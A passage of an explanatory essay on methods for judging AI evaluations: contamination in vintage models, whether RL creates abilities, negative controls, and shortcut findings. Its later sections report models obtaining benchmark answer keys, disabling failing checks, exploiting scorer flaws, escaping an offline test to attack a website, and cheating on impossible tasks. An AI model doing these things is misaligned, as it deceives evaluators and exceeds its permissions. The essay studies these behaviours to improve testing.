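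Where the count holds, it covers the whole set of combinations, so nobody has to search for each one. But it provides no evidence that the model can invent a method, and the grader still has to decide whether a sentence contains a red herring.

### A model from 1930

All these methods have to work around training data that contains most of what people have published. Vintage models avoid much of this problem because they are trained only on old text, so later discoveries and inventions can serve as test questions with known answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

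In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and numeracy.

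The researchers then tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language released in 1991. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave the models problems from the HumanEval benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

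In Talkie's most striking success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying that function and changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

That is possible, but in 100 attempts talkie could also have succeeded by luck. The line of code has four arithmetic operators. If a model copied it and replaced one operator at random with one of four others, it would make the right change once in 16 attempts on average, and almost certainly at least once in 100. A better test would give the second function a name unrelated to decoding. If talkie then changed the plus to a minus just as often, its success would not show that it understood the task.

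Even if the model did understand, its success had a close precedent. Only the notation was new to it. The prompt supplied nearly all of the code, and people were decoding such ciphers by shifting the letters back long before 1931.

### Leaks from the future

Levine and colleagues' own checks found contamination in the vintage model talkie, although they describe such models as "contamination-free by construction". Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal, with some of the dates wrong. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get into a collection of old text when a library catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book has a new introduction.

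Modern influence also entered through later training. The researchers took their first conversation examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used one modern Claude model to score talkie's answers and another to produce practice conversations with it. They accept that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to the period.

How much a leak matters depends on the test. Leaked text about Roosevelt would not help talkie write Python, but it would spoil a test of whether the model could predict the New Deal. Testers therefore need to search for leaks relevant to their specific test.

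### Physics before Einstein

Leaks matter a great deal for GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model meant to rediscover parts of modern physics. Its developer, who publishes as mhla, trained it on 22 billion tokens of text labelled as pre-1900, then on physics texts and example conversations. Finally, the developer used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning about physics, which made such answers more likely.

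The prompts describe observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, mhla lists three: the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal; the radiation from a perfectly black hot object; and radioactive decay. The model has to work out why the old theories fail. On the model card, mhla reports a "physics eval score" of 0.58 without explaining what earns a point, and says that a later version did better.

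The rewards supply information that physicists in 1900 did not have. Someone who knows modern physics can reward answers that move towards it, and hundreds of rounds of rewards can bring a model much closer to modern physics without a single modern document. The prompts help too, because they pick out the observations that turned out to matter. The developer also chose the version of the model that scored highest on the evaluation, and a score selected this way tends to overstate the model's ability.

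The training texts could also have contained the explanations for two of the three observations. mhla's card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and mhla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* says that the physics texts ran up to 1905. By then, Max Planck had published his explanation of black-body radiation, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactive decay as one element turning into another. Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect did not appear until 1905, so that test is the fairest of the three.

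The developer did train another base model on pre-1900 text only, and filtered the physics texts for anachronisms. But its card reports no physics score, and mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists it among working models "not for general use". mhla's *GPT-1905* describes a sister model whose training text covers Planck's early work but not relativity or the photon. Giving the same black-body questions to both models, without any rewards, would give only a rough idea of how much Planck's work helps, because GPT-1905 also had more text to learn from, about 40 billion tokens.

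### Checking a cutoff of 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful search for leaks. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. They also drew the answers in its conversation training from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

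They then tested the model on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. In one check, they measured how improbable each event's description was under the model, in bits per byte of text. The figure rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, as expected. For a modern model, it stayed roughly flat. The cutoff therefore had a broad effect, but an average can hide a few leaked events.

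The other check asked the model what each event was and when it happened. The conversational version trained on more examples gave the right year and some other correct information for only 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones. Without the year requirement, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%.

The low figures for later events are only weak evidence against leaks, because the model recalls few events of any kind. If it recalls leaked events as readily as genuine ones, a score of 0.6% out of a possible 20.3% means that its training data covers about 3% of the later events. The stricter version of the check also gave 0.0% for talkie, although its developers already knew that it had some leaks.

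Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated journal volumes. Library records often date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can appear in a collection of text from before 1913. Testers can fix that fault, but they can't use this check to find leaked attitudes or ways of reasoning, because those don't have dates.

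### What small models can show

Vintage models are weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, talkie scores 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Part of the problem is the quality of their training text. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-scanned old books as from the same books transcribed by people, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

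The wording of test questions also partly explains vintage models' low scores. When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues rewrote everyday HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A vintage model may therefore fail a modern question only because the wording is unfamiliar.

But the gap remains even when the questions suit talkie better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about the period from 1831 to 1930, taking most of the answers from texts of the time. Talkie did best of the models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, but it still usually gave a wrong or anachronistic alternative a higher probability than the authentic answer. When the models had to write their own answers, the conversational version of talkie scored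 22.6% on knowledge and inference, compared with 96.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. If talkie can't invent something that people invented in 1936, that is almost no evidence about whether a much stronger model could have done so from the same text. A success would be hard to dismiss if talkie had no hints and its training text had no leak on the subject. So far, the published successes are either small edits to examples or physics answers produced with too much help.

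Asking a strong modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is not a substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such instructions do not reliably keep out later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly related to the question.

Researchers need a much larger vintage model. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, however, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as "currently one of the largest" models of its kind, and it was the largest vintage model that Underwood's team tested. A larger model would make failures more informative, but it would need more text, and leaks would be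 harder to find in a collection that size.

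## Does further training create an ability or bring out an existing one?

GPT-1900 may have learned some physics from the rewards in its training, or the rewards may only have made it more likely to give answers it could already produce. The same uncertainty applies to most leading models, because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to improve their mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a score of 1 if its final result is right or its code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely.

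The model learns only from its own answers, without being shown any solutions, so very fast progress is a reason to doubt that it has gained a new ability. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and its scores rose markedly within 50 training steps. A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics in so few steps, but it could stop doing something that had been lowering its scores.

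*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that dictating the first two tokens of a reply can bring a base model, which has had only pretraining, close to the performance of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can't contain a method of reasoning, so in those cases the base model must already have had most of the ability.

### Giving the base model more attempts

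*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained with reinforcement learning. It used six mathematics benchmarks and made similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

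The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

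A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But in 128 attempts, the base model has more than a 90% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only A. Yue and colleagues similarly found that, as training went on, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

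They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. A comparison with distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one, supports their method. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect a gain that the base model doesn't match with extra attempts. Their other evidence is weaker. They found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but checked this on only two problems.

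### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k is therefore misleading for numerical answers when *k* is large. It proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum proportion of attempts succeeds, and finds that this changes the ranking of popular training methods.

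Requiring a minimum proportion of correct answers excludes lucky guesses, but also the rare genuine successes that the dispute is about. Checking the reasoning is more direct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another language model to check it and found that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning had inflated the ordinary pass@k scores. However, the checker was a small model and could make mistakes.

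Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, it had produced at least one sound solution to 24. It had done the same for five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results are consistent with them, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

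A smaller experiment avoids most of the problem by using fewer attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts on average, far too often for guessing. So training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

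### Puzzles the base model never solved

These results don't show that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. When a base model already solves a problem now and then, training gives it little incentive to learn anything new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that many benchmarks consist largely of such problems, so average scores hide new skills on the harder problems.

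Longer training is one way to look for new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under scoring that ignored formatting. The improvement is real, but it could come from the model more reliably solving problems it had already solved occasionally.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts with problems for which this explanation is much harder to defend. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so neither could have been in the training data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 12,800 attempts (128 on each of 100 test puzzles), so its average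 success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work at first because the model produced none. The researchers therefore began by rewarding programs for the share of test cases they passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising sharply. By the end, the model solved all the test puzzles.

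Even here, training worked by making occasional successes more common. The model wrote 768 programs at each step, so a success rate of 0.5% would have supplied about four correct ones to reinforce. But by then the early rewards had changed the model, and it was writing programs that the original almost never wrote. Many rounds of reinforcing a model's occasional successes can therefore give it an ability it did not have at the start.

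The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on some new combinations of features, such as a moving container with gravity, then rose from almost zero to 60–70%. On qualitatively new cases, such as balls that repeat the same path forever, it stayed near zero.

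### Learning to chain skills together

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`, and taught a Llama model what each one did. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, and tested it on functions left out of this second round of training.

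| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. With perfect chaining, it would have scored about 81% on chains of two functions and 73% on chains of three, so it lacked the skill to chain them. Training on two-function chains also raised accuracy on four-function chains from 1% to 15%, although the model had not been trained on chains that long.

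But Llama had been trained on many nested functions in ordinary computer code, and the first stage of training may have made it tend to apply one function and stop. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that the researchers had suppressed. *Select and Improve* (2026) partly supports this reading. In its experiments on chained algebra problems, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve chains of three to five parts only if earlier training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill.

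Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled all of the pretraining data, which removed the uncertainty about what the model had already seen. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, they pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This is strong evidence that training can build a procedure out of simpler ones, though the setting is much simpler than ordinary mathematics.

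The outcome seems to depend a great deal on what the training rewards. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they mostly failed when a problem needed two of the skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the model could already solve many of these chains after ordinary training, the gain is better evidence of a strengthened skill than of a new one.

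A problem's structure, as well as its length, affects how readily models learn to solve it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and with new arrangements of steps. They mastered calculations that split into two equal halves before those that formed a long chain, and remained unreliable on some kinds of chain.

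### The random-reward episode

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when it was trained with worthless rewards. Before that training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
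| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama models and OLMo 2 mostly gained little from worthless rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, worthless rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, but the training algorithm, GRPO, can still use them to push a model in one direction. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its old value. Once the probability passes either limit, only pushes back towards the old value count. A token with a probability of 85% can never pass its upper limit, which would be 102%, so it receives only upward corrections, and likely tokens become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit,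 the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO came to favour whichever had been more likely at the start.

For this Qwen model, one likely behaviour was writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training on coin tosses. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. If those accuracy rates had stayed fixed, the extra code would have raised its score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

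Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It completed no questions this way on a newer test. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training, while random rewards produced no reliable gain.

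The completions leave little doubt that the model had seen many of the questions. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains. Writing code that it cannot run may help a model set up a competition problem but not work out a long calculation. Random rewards could therefore have failed to improve arithmetic even if memory played no part in the gains on MATH-500.

### Baselines that were too low

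Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. The random-rewards paper put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49% on MATH-500 before training, but other researchers had measured it at about 64%. Starting from 64%, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to about 6 or 7.

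A reader of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that a better test set-up might also have added 15 points to the trained model's score. The critics agreed that somebody should test both versions under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues came close to doing so. They found that the standard chat format badly lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without that format.

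Prompts alone can also reproduce most of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points with no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text. So 15 to 19 of the 21.4 points needed no training, and the remaining 2 to 6 are not much more than the sampling error on a 500-question test.

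The code, the prompts and the low baseline overlap, so their shares of the gain can't be added. Memory overlaps with them too, because it may explain why the model already had the right answers for training to bring out. To estimate memory's share, researchers would need to check whether the newly solved questions were mainly ones the model could complete from partial text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still regards the cause as open, and describes a rival view that the bias in GRPO is too small to matter and that strong models from other families can also gain.

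Correct rewards added 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than rewards assigned by coin toss, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain from training in mathematics did not depend on the rewards being right. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies include worthless rewards as a control.

### A test for a particular ability

To find out whether training created an ability, testers need new problems with answers too complicated to guess. They should give the base model a large, fixed number of attempts at each problem, say 1,000, and set aside the ones it never solves. They should then give the trained model 1,000 attempts at each of these. It should solve many of them if training created the ability, and few if training only brought out an existing one. Testers should also give the base model a second 1,000 attempts at each, because it will solve some that it missed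 the first time by bad luck.

Testers must give the base model a fair chance to succeed by using the best available prompt, a suitable opening phrase and a few worked examples. They can also train a copy of it on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this method to measure how much performance a model can reach without any feedback on correctness. If the copy learns to do a task, correct rewards were not necessary for learning it.

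Testers should also state the success rate they can rule out. If the base model fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its chance of success on each attempt is probably below 0.3%. If further training then lets it solve the problem most of the time, that gain matters to users, even if the base model would have reached the answer with enough attempts.

The mathematics gains that Yue and colleagues studied mostly fail this test, because the base models solved nearly all the same problems. The Manufactoria result passes the main part of the test. It would be even more convincing if the original model also failed when its prompt included several solved puzzles.

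## Did the system do the task the test was meant to pose?

A system can pass a test without doing the task the test's designers intended. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s. A commission watched Hans in 1904 and correctly concluded that there was no trickery. Von Osten himself believed the horse could do arithmetic.

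The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. If the questioner held up a number without looking at it, Hans nearly always tapped the wrong answer. He also did badly in blinkers that hid the questioner. Pfungst eventually found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads a little without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw that movement.

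Doing arithmetic doesn't require an onlooker who knows the answer. When Pfungst made sure that no onlooker knew it, the horse Hans stopped answering correctly, so he had been relying on a cue. Testers can also take away something the ability does require and see whether the system still succeeds. Hans gave right answers to questions that people only thought and did not say aloud, which no skill at arithmetic could explain.

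A test with the necessary information removed is a negative control. The system should fail it, or do no better than guessing, unless the test has a flaw it can exploit. The control can expose a flaw that the tester hasn't identified, as Pfungst's blind trials did before he had spotted the head movements.

### Image tests without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail, so an explanation that mentions a shadow on a lung doesn't show that the model used the image.

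The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes/no questions, so guessing gets half of them right. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its score. Subtracting the 20 percentage points expected from guessing from both scores lowers that share to about 52%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction lowers the share from 49% to 31%. Some medical questions also include a written case description, which a doctor could use to narrow down the diagnosis without the image.

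More damaging evidence came from a small text-only model that the researchers trained on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore score highly on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays. The result does not show that the other models got their scores this way, because the text-only model had trained on the benchmark's own training questions.

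Negative controls need elicitation too. With the image removed, GPT-5.1 mostly did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Benchmark designers often use the guessing version to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some of them.

The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks remained. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This method removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the method would remove about half of a sound benchmark. Asadi and colleagues recommend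 the cleaned versions only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. It would be fairer to ask each question several times without the image and remove only those that models get right much more often than they would by guessing.

### Multiple-choice tests without the question

The same method works on text. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question.

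| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro, also without its images | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four. Its designers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right answers easier to pick out. A small model scored 23% with only a prompt and needed training to exploit this flaw fully.

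A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Similarly, *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats a comparison of answers with and without the picture as only a proxy, because the output doesn't show whether the model used the picture. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested the text case directly in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, using 820 commonsense questions designed to catch models that relied too heavily on the answer choices. None of the 12 models seemed to do so when it could also see the question.

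Models that answer correctly without seeing the question can also be doing some reasoning. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that models could sometimes infer the missing question from the answer options. This is a kind of ability, but not the one the test was meant to measure. In more recent models, reasoning seems to help mostly when the question is shown. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that letting models reason improved accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons with the question, but in only 15 without it.

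The simplest remedy is to remove the answer options, have the model write its own answer, and use a second model to check whether it matches the official one. Chandak and colleagues compared this method with multiple choice on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program can grade written answers reliably. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with that program, multiple choice scored 0.26 and matching by a small model scored 0.97. In most of the multiple-choice errors, the model chose the correct option but got the problem wrong when it had to write the answer itself.

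### Beer and race in X-rays

Testers can't take away what an ability requires unless they know what it is. With medical images they often don't, because an X-ray may contain information that no doctor has noticed. It may also contain clues that give away the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several, including the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which some networks use to recognise the condition.

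In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained a simple image-recognition network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer. Its AUC was 0.73, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of patients, one who avoided beer and one who didn't, 73% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For predicting who avoided refried beans, the AUC was 0.63. The network also produced maps of the parts of the knee it had supposedly used. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls these maps "spurious".

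A network could use knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid beer, even though knees don't show what people drink, because X-rays carry traces of factors such as the clinic and the equipment, and drinking habits vary from place to place. Suppose two clinics have equal numbers of patients, and 20% of patients avoid beer at one and 60% at the other. A network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of about 0.71. Hill and colleagues found that the predictions depended on several background variables, and that they couldn't simply edit the relevant features out of the images.

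Two years earlier, Gichoya and colleagues had published a result that sounded just as unlikely. Their networks predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists could not do this, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that nobody had known it was possible. Gichoya's team checked the obvious confounders, meaning other differences between the groups that the networks might have detected.

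| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from this alone | AUC 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | AUC 0.61 |
| Breast density, in mammograms | Predict race from this alone | AUC 0.61 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightness differences that show it | The networks still worked |
| The hospital | Test on images from other hospitals | The networks still worked |
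| One telltale part of the body | Cover or cut out parts of the image | No single part explained the result |
| Fine detail or overall shape | Filter out one or the other | The networks still did much better than guessing, even on some images that looked blank to people |

These checks make the result much more credible than the beer prediction, but nobody has identified which features of the images the networks use. Ruling out confounders one at a time doesn't rule out a combination of them, and testing at other hospitals doesn't help if those hospitals share the same practices. Lotter (2024) found that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence the networks' predictions of race, so part of the signal may come from how the images are made. The networks can still predict the recorded label for new patients, which was the test's task. It would have been a mistake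 to dismiss the result because radiologists couldn't match it.

Covering parts of an image doesn't expose every shortcut either. *Mask of Truth* used this method to find strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-ray networks, but warns that shortcuts can stay hidden. In its glaucoma tests, accuracy alone did not reveal them.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web or run programs may find an existing copy of the answer, while a model without tools has only its prompt and what it learned in training.

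Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions. The agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face while answering about 3.4% of the questions. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, the leak added only about half a percentage point to the total score, but the scores of leading models may differ by no more than that.

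The study also shows why testers should compare results on the same questions with and without the leak. When one agent could no longer reach the site, it did worse on the GPQA questions whose answers it had found there. Agents that found answers had done no better on those questions than on the rest, probably because the questions were harder than average, which hid the effect of the leak.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes a more unusual leak in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take a long web search to answer. Across 1,266 problems, the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 took 11 answers from benchmark material on the web. Most came from ordinary sources such as research papers, but in two cases the model inferred that it might be taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the answer key. Sixteen other attempts to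 get the key failed, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

When Anthropic reran the 11 problems with the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight of them, and its BrowseComp score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The two successes are evidence that the model can recognise an unnamed test and obtain its answers, which is hard but is not the ability BrowseComp measures.

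The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, looked for cheating in its own past tests and published the results in December 2025. It found that two kinds of cheating were rare: finding the solution, and fooling the scoring program, which is a form of reward hacking. In 498 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 looked up the real fix twice. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by exploiting the tests, once by disabling the check that kept failing. Without those five passes, o4-mini's score would drop by one percentage point.

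Unintended solutions distort scores more on a small benchmark. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, each requiring the agent to attack a server through a particular security flaw. Several models produced the required effect without using that flaw, and each such pass raised a model's score by almost seven percentage points. Failed attempts at cheating were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models tested on a set of hacking puzzles tried to guess answers at least once, and none of the guesses worked.

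More recent agents seem to look up solutions much more often. According to MIRI, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended after giving up on SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution, so the original score is a poor measure of programming ability. But the BrowseComp re-run suggests that counting all of those tasks as failures would also be a mistake, because the model might have solved some unaided.

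Testers who cut off web access as a precaution have to check that the block works. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* how OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

### Sakana's fast programs

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had written programs that ran common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster on Nvidia's graphics chips. Outside programmers tried the code and could not reproduce the gains. One program was about three times slower than the ordinary version. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the checker handled memory. The flaw let some programs pass without a proper check of their results, so a program could appear fast by skipping the work.

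Searching for the fastest program makes this kind of error likely. If one program in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a search through 3,000 programs has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and its impossible speed will rank it first.

Sakana could have caught the problem with a negative control, by giving the checker a program that does nothing and seeing whether it passed. Another check is to compare a program's speed with the hardware's physical limits. A chip that can move 3,000 gigabytes of data a second needs at least a third of a millisecond to read one gigabyte from its main memory, so a program that appears to do it faster has not read all the data. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents of similar flaws in agent benchmarks into eight recurring types. Mathematicians who check AI proofs by computer also have to guard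 against proofs that exploit flaws in the checker.

### Tasks that nobody can do

Testers can apply the same control to a model by giving it an impossible task, for example by changing a programming test so that it contradicts the instructions. Nobody can then follow the instructions and pass, so every pass is an artefact. Some of the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified were unintentionally close to impossible in this way, and GPT-5.2's success on them showed that it had seen the answers in training.

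*Reward Hacking* gives Anthropic's figures for how often two of its models cheated on impossible tasks.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, with a prompt against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using the interface, with a prompt against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

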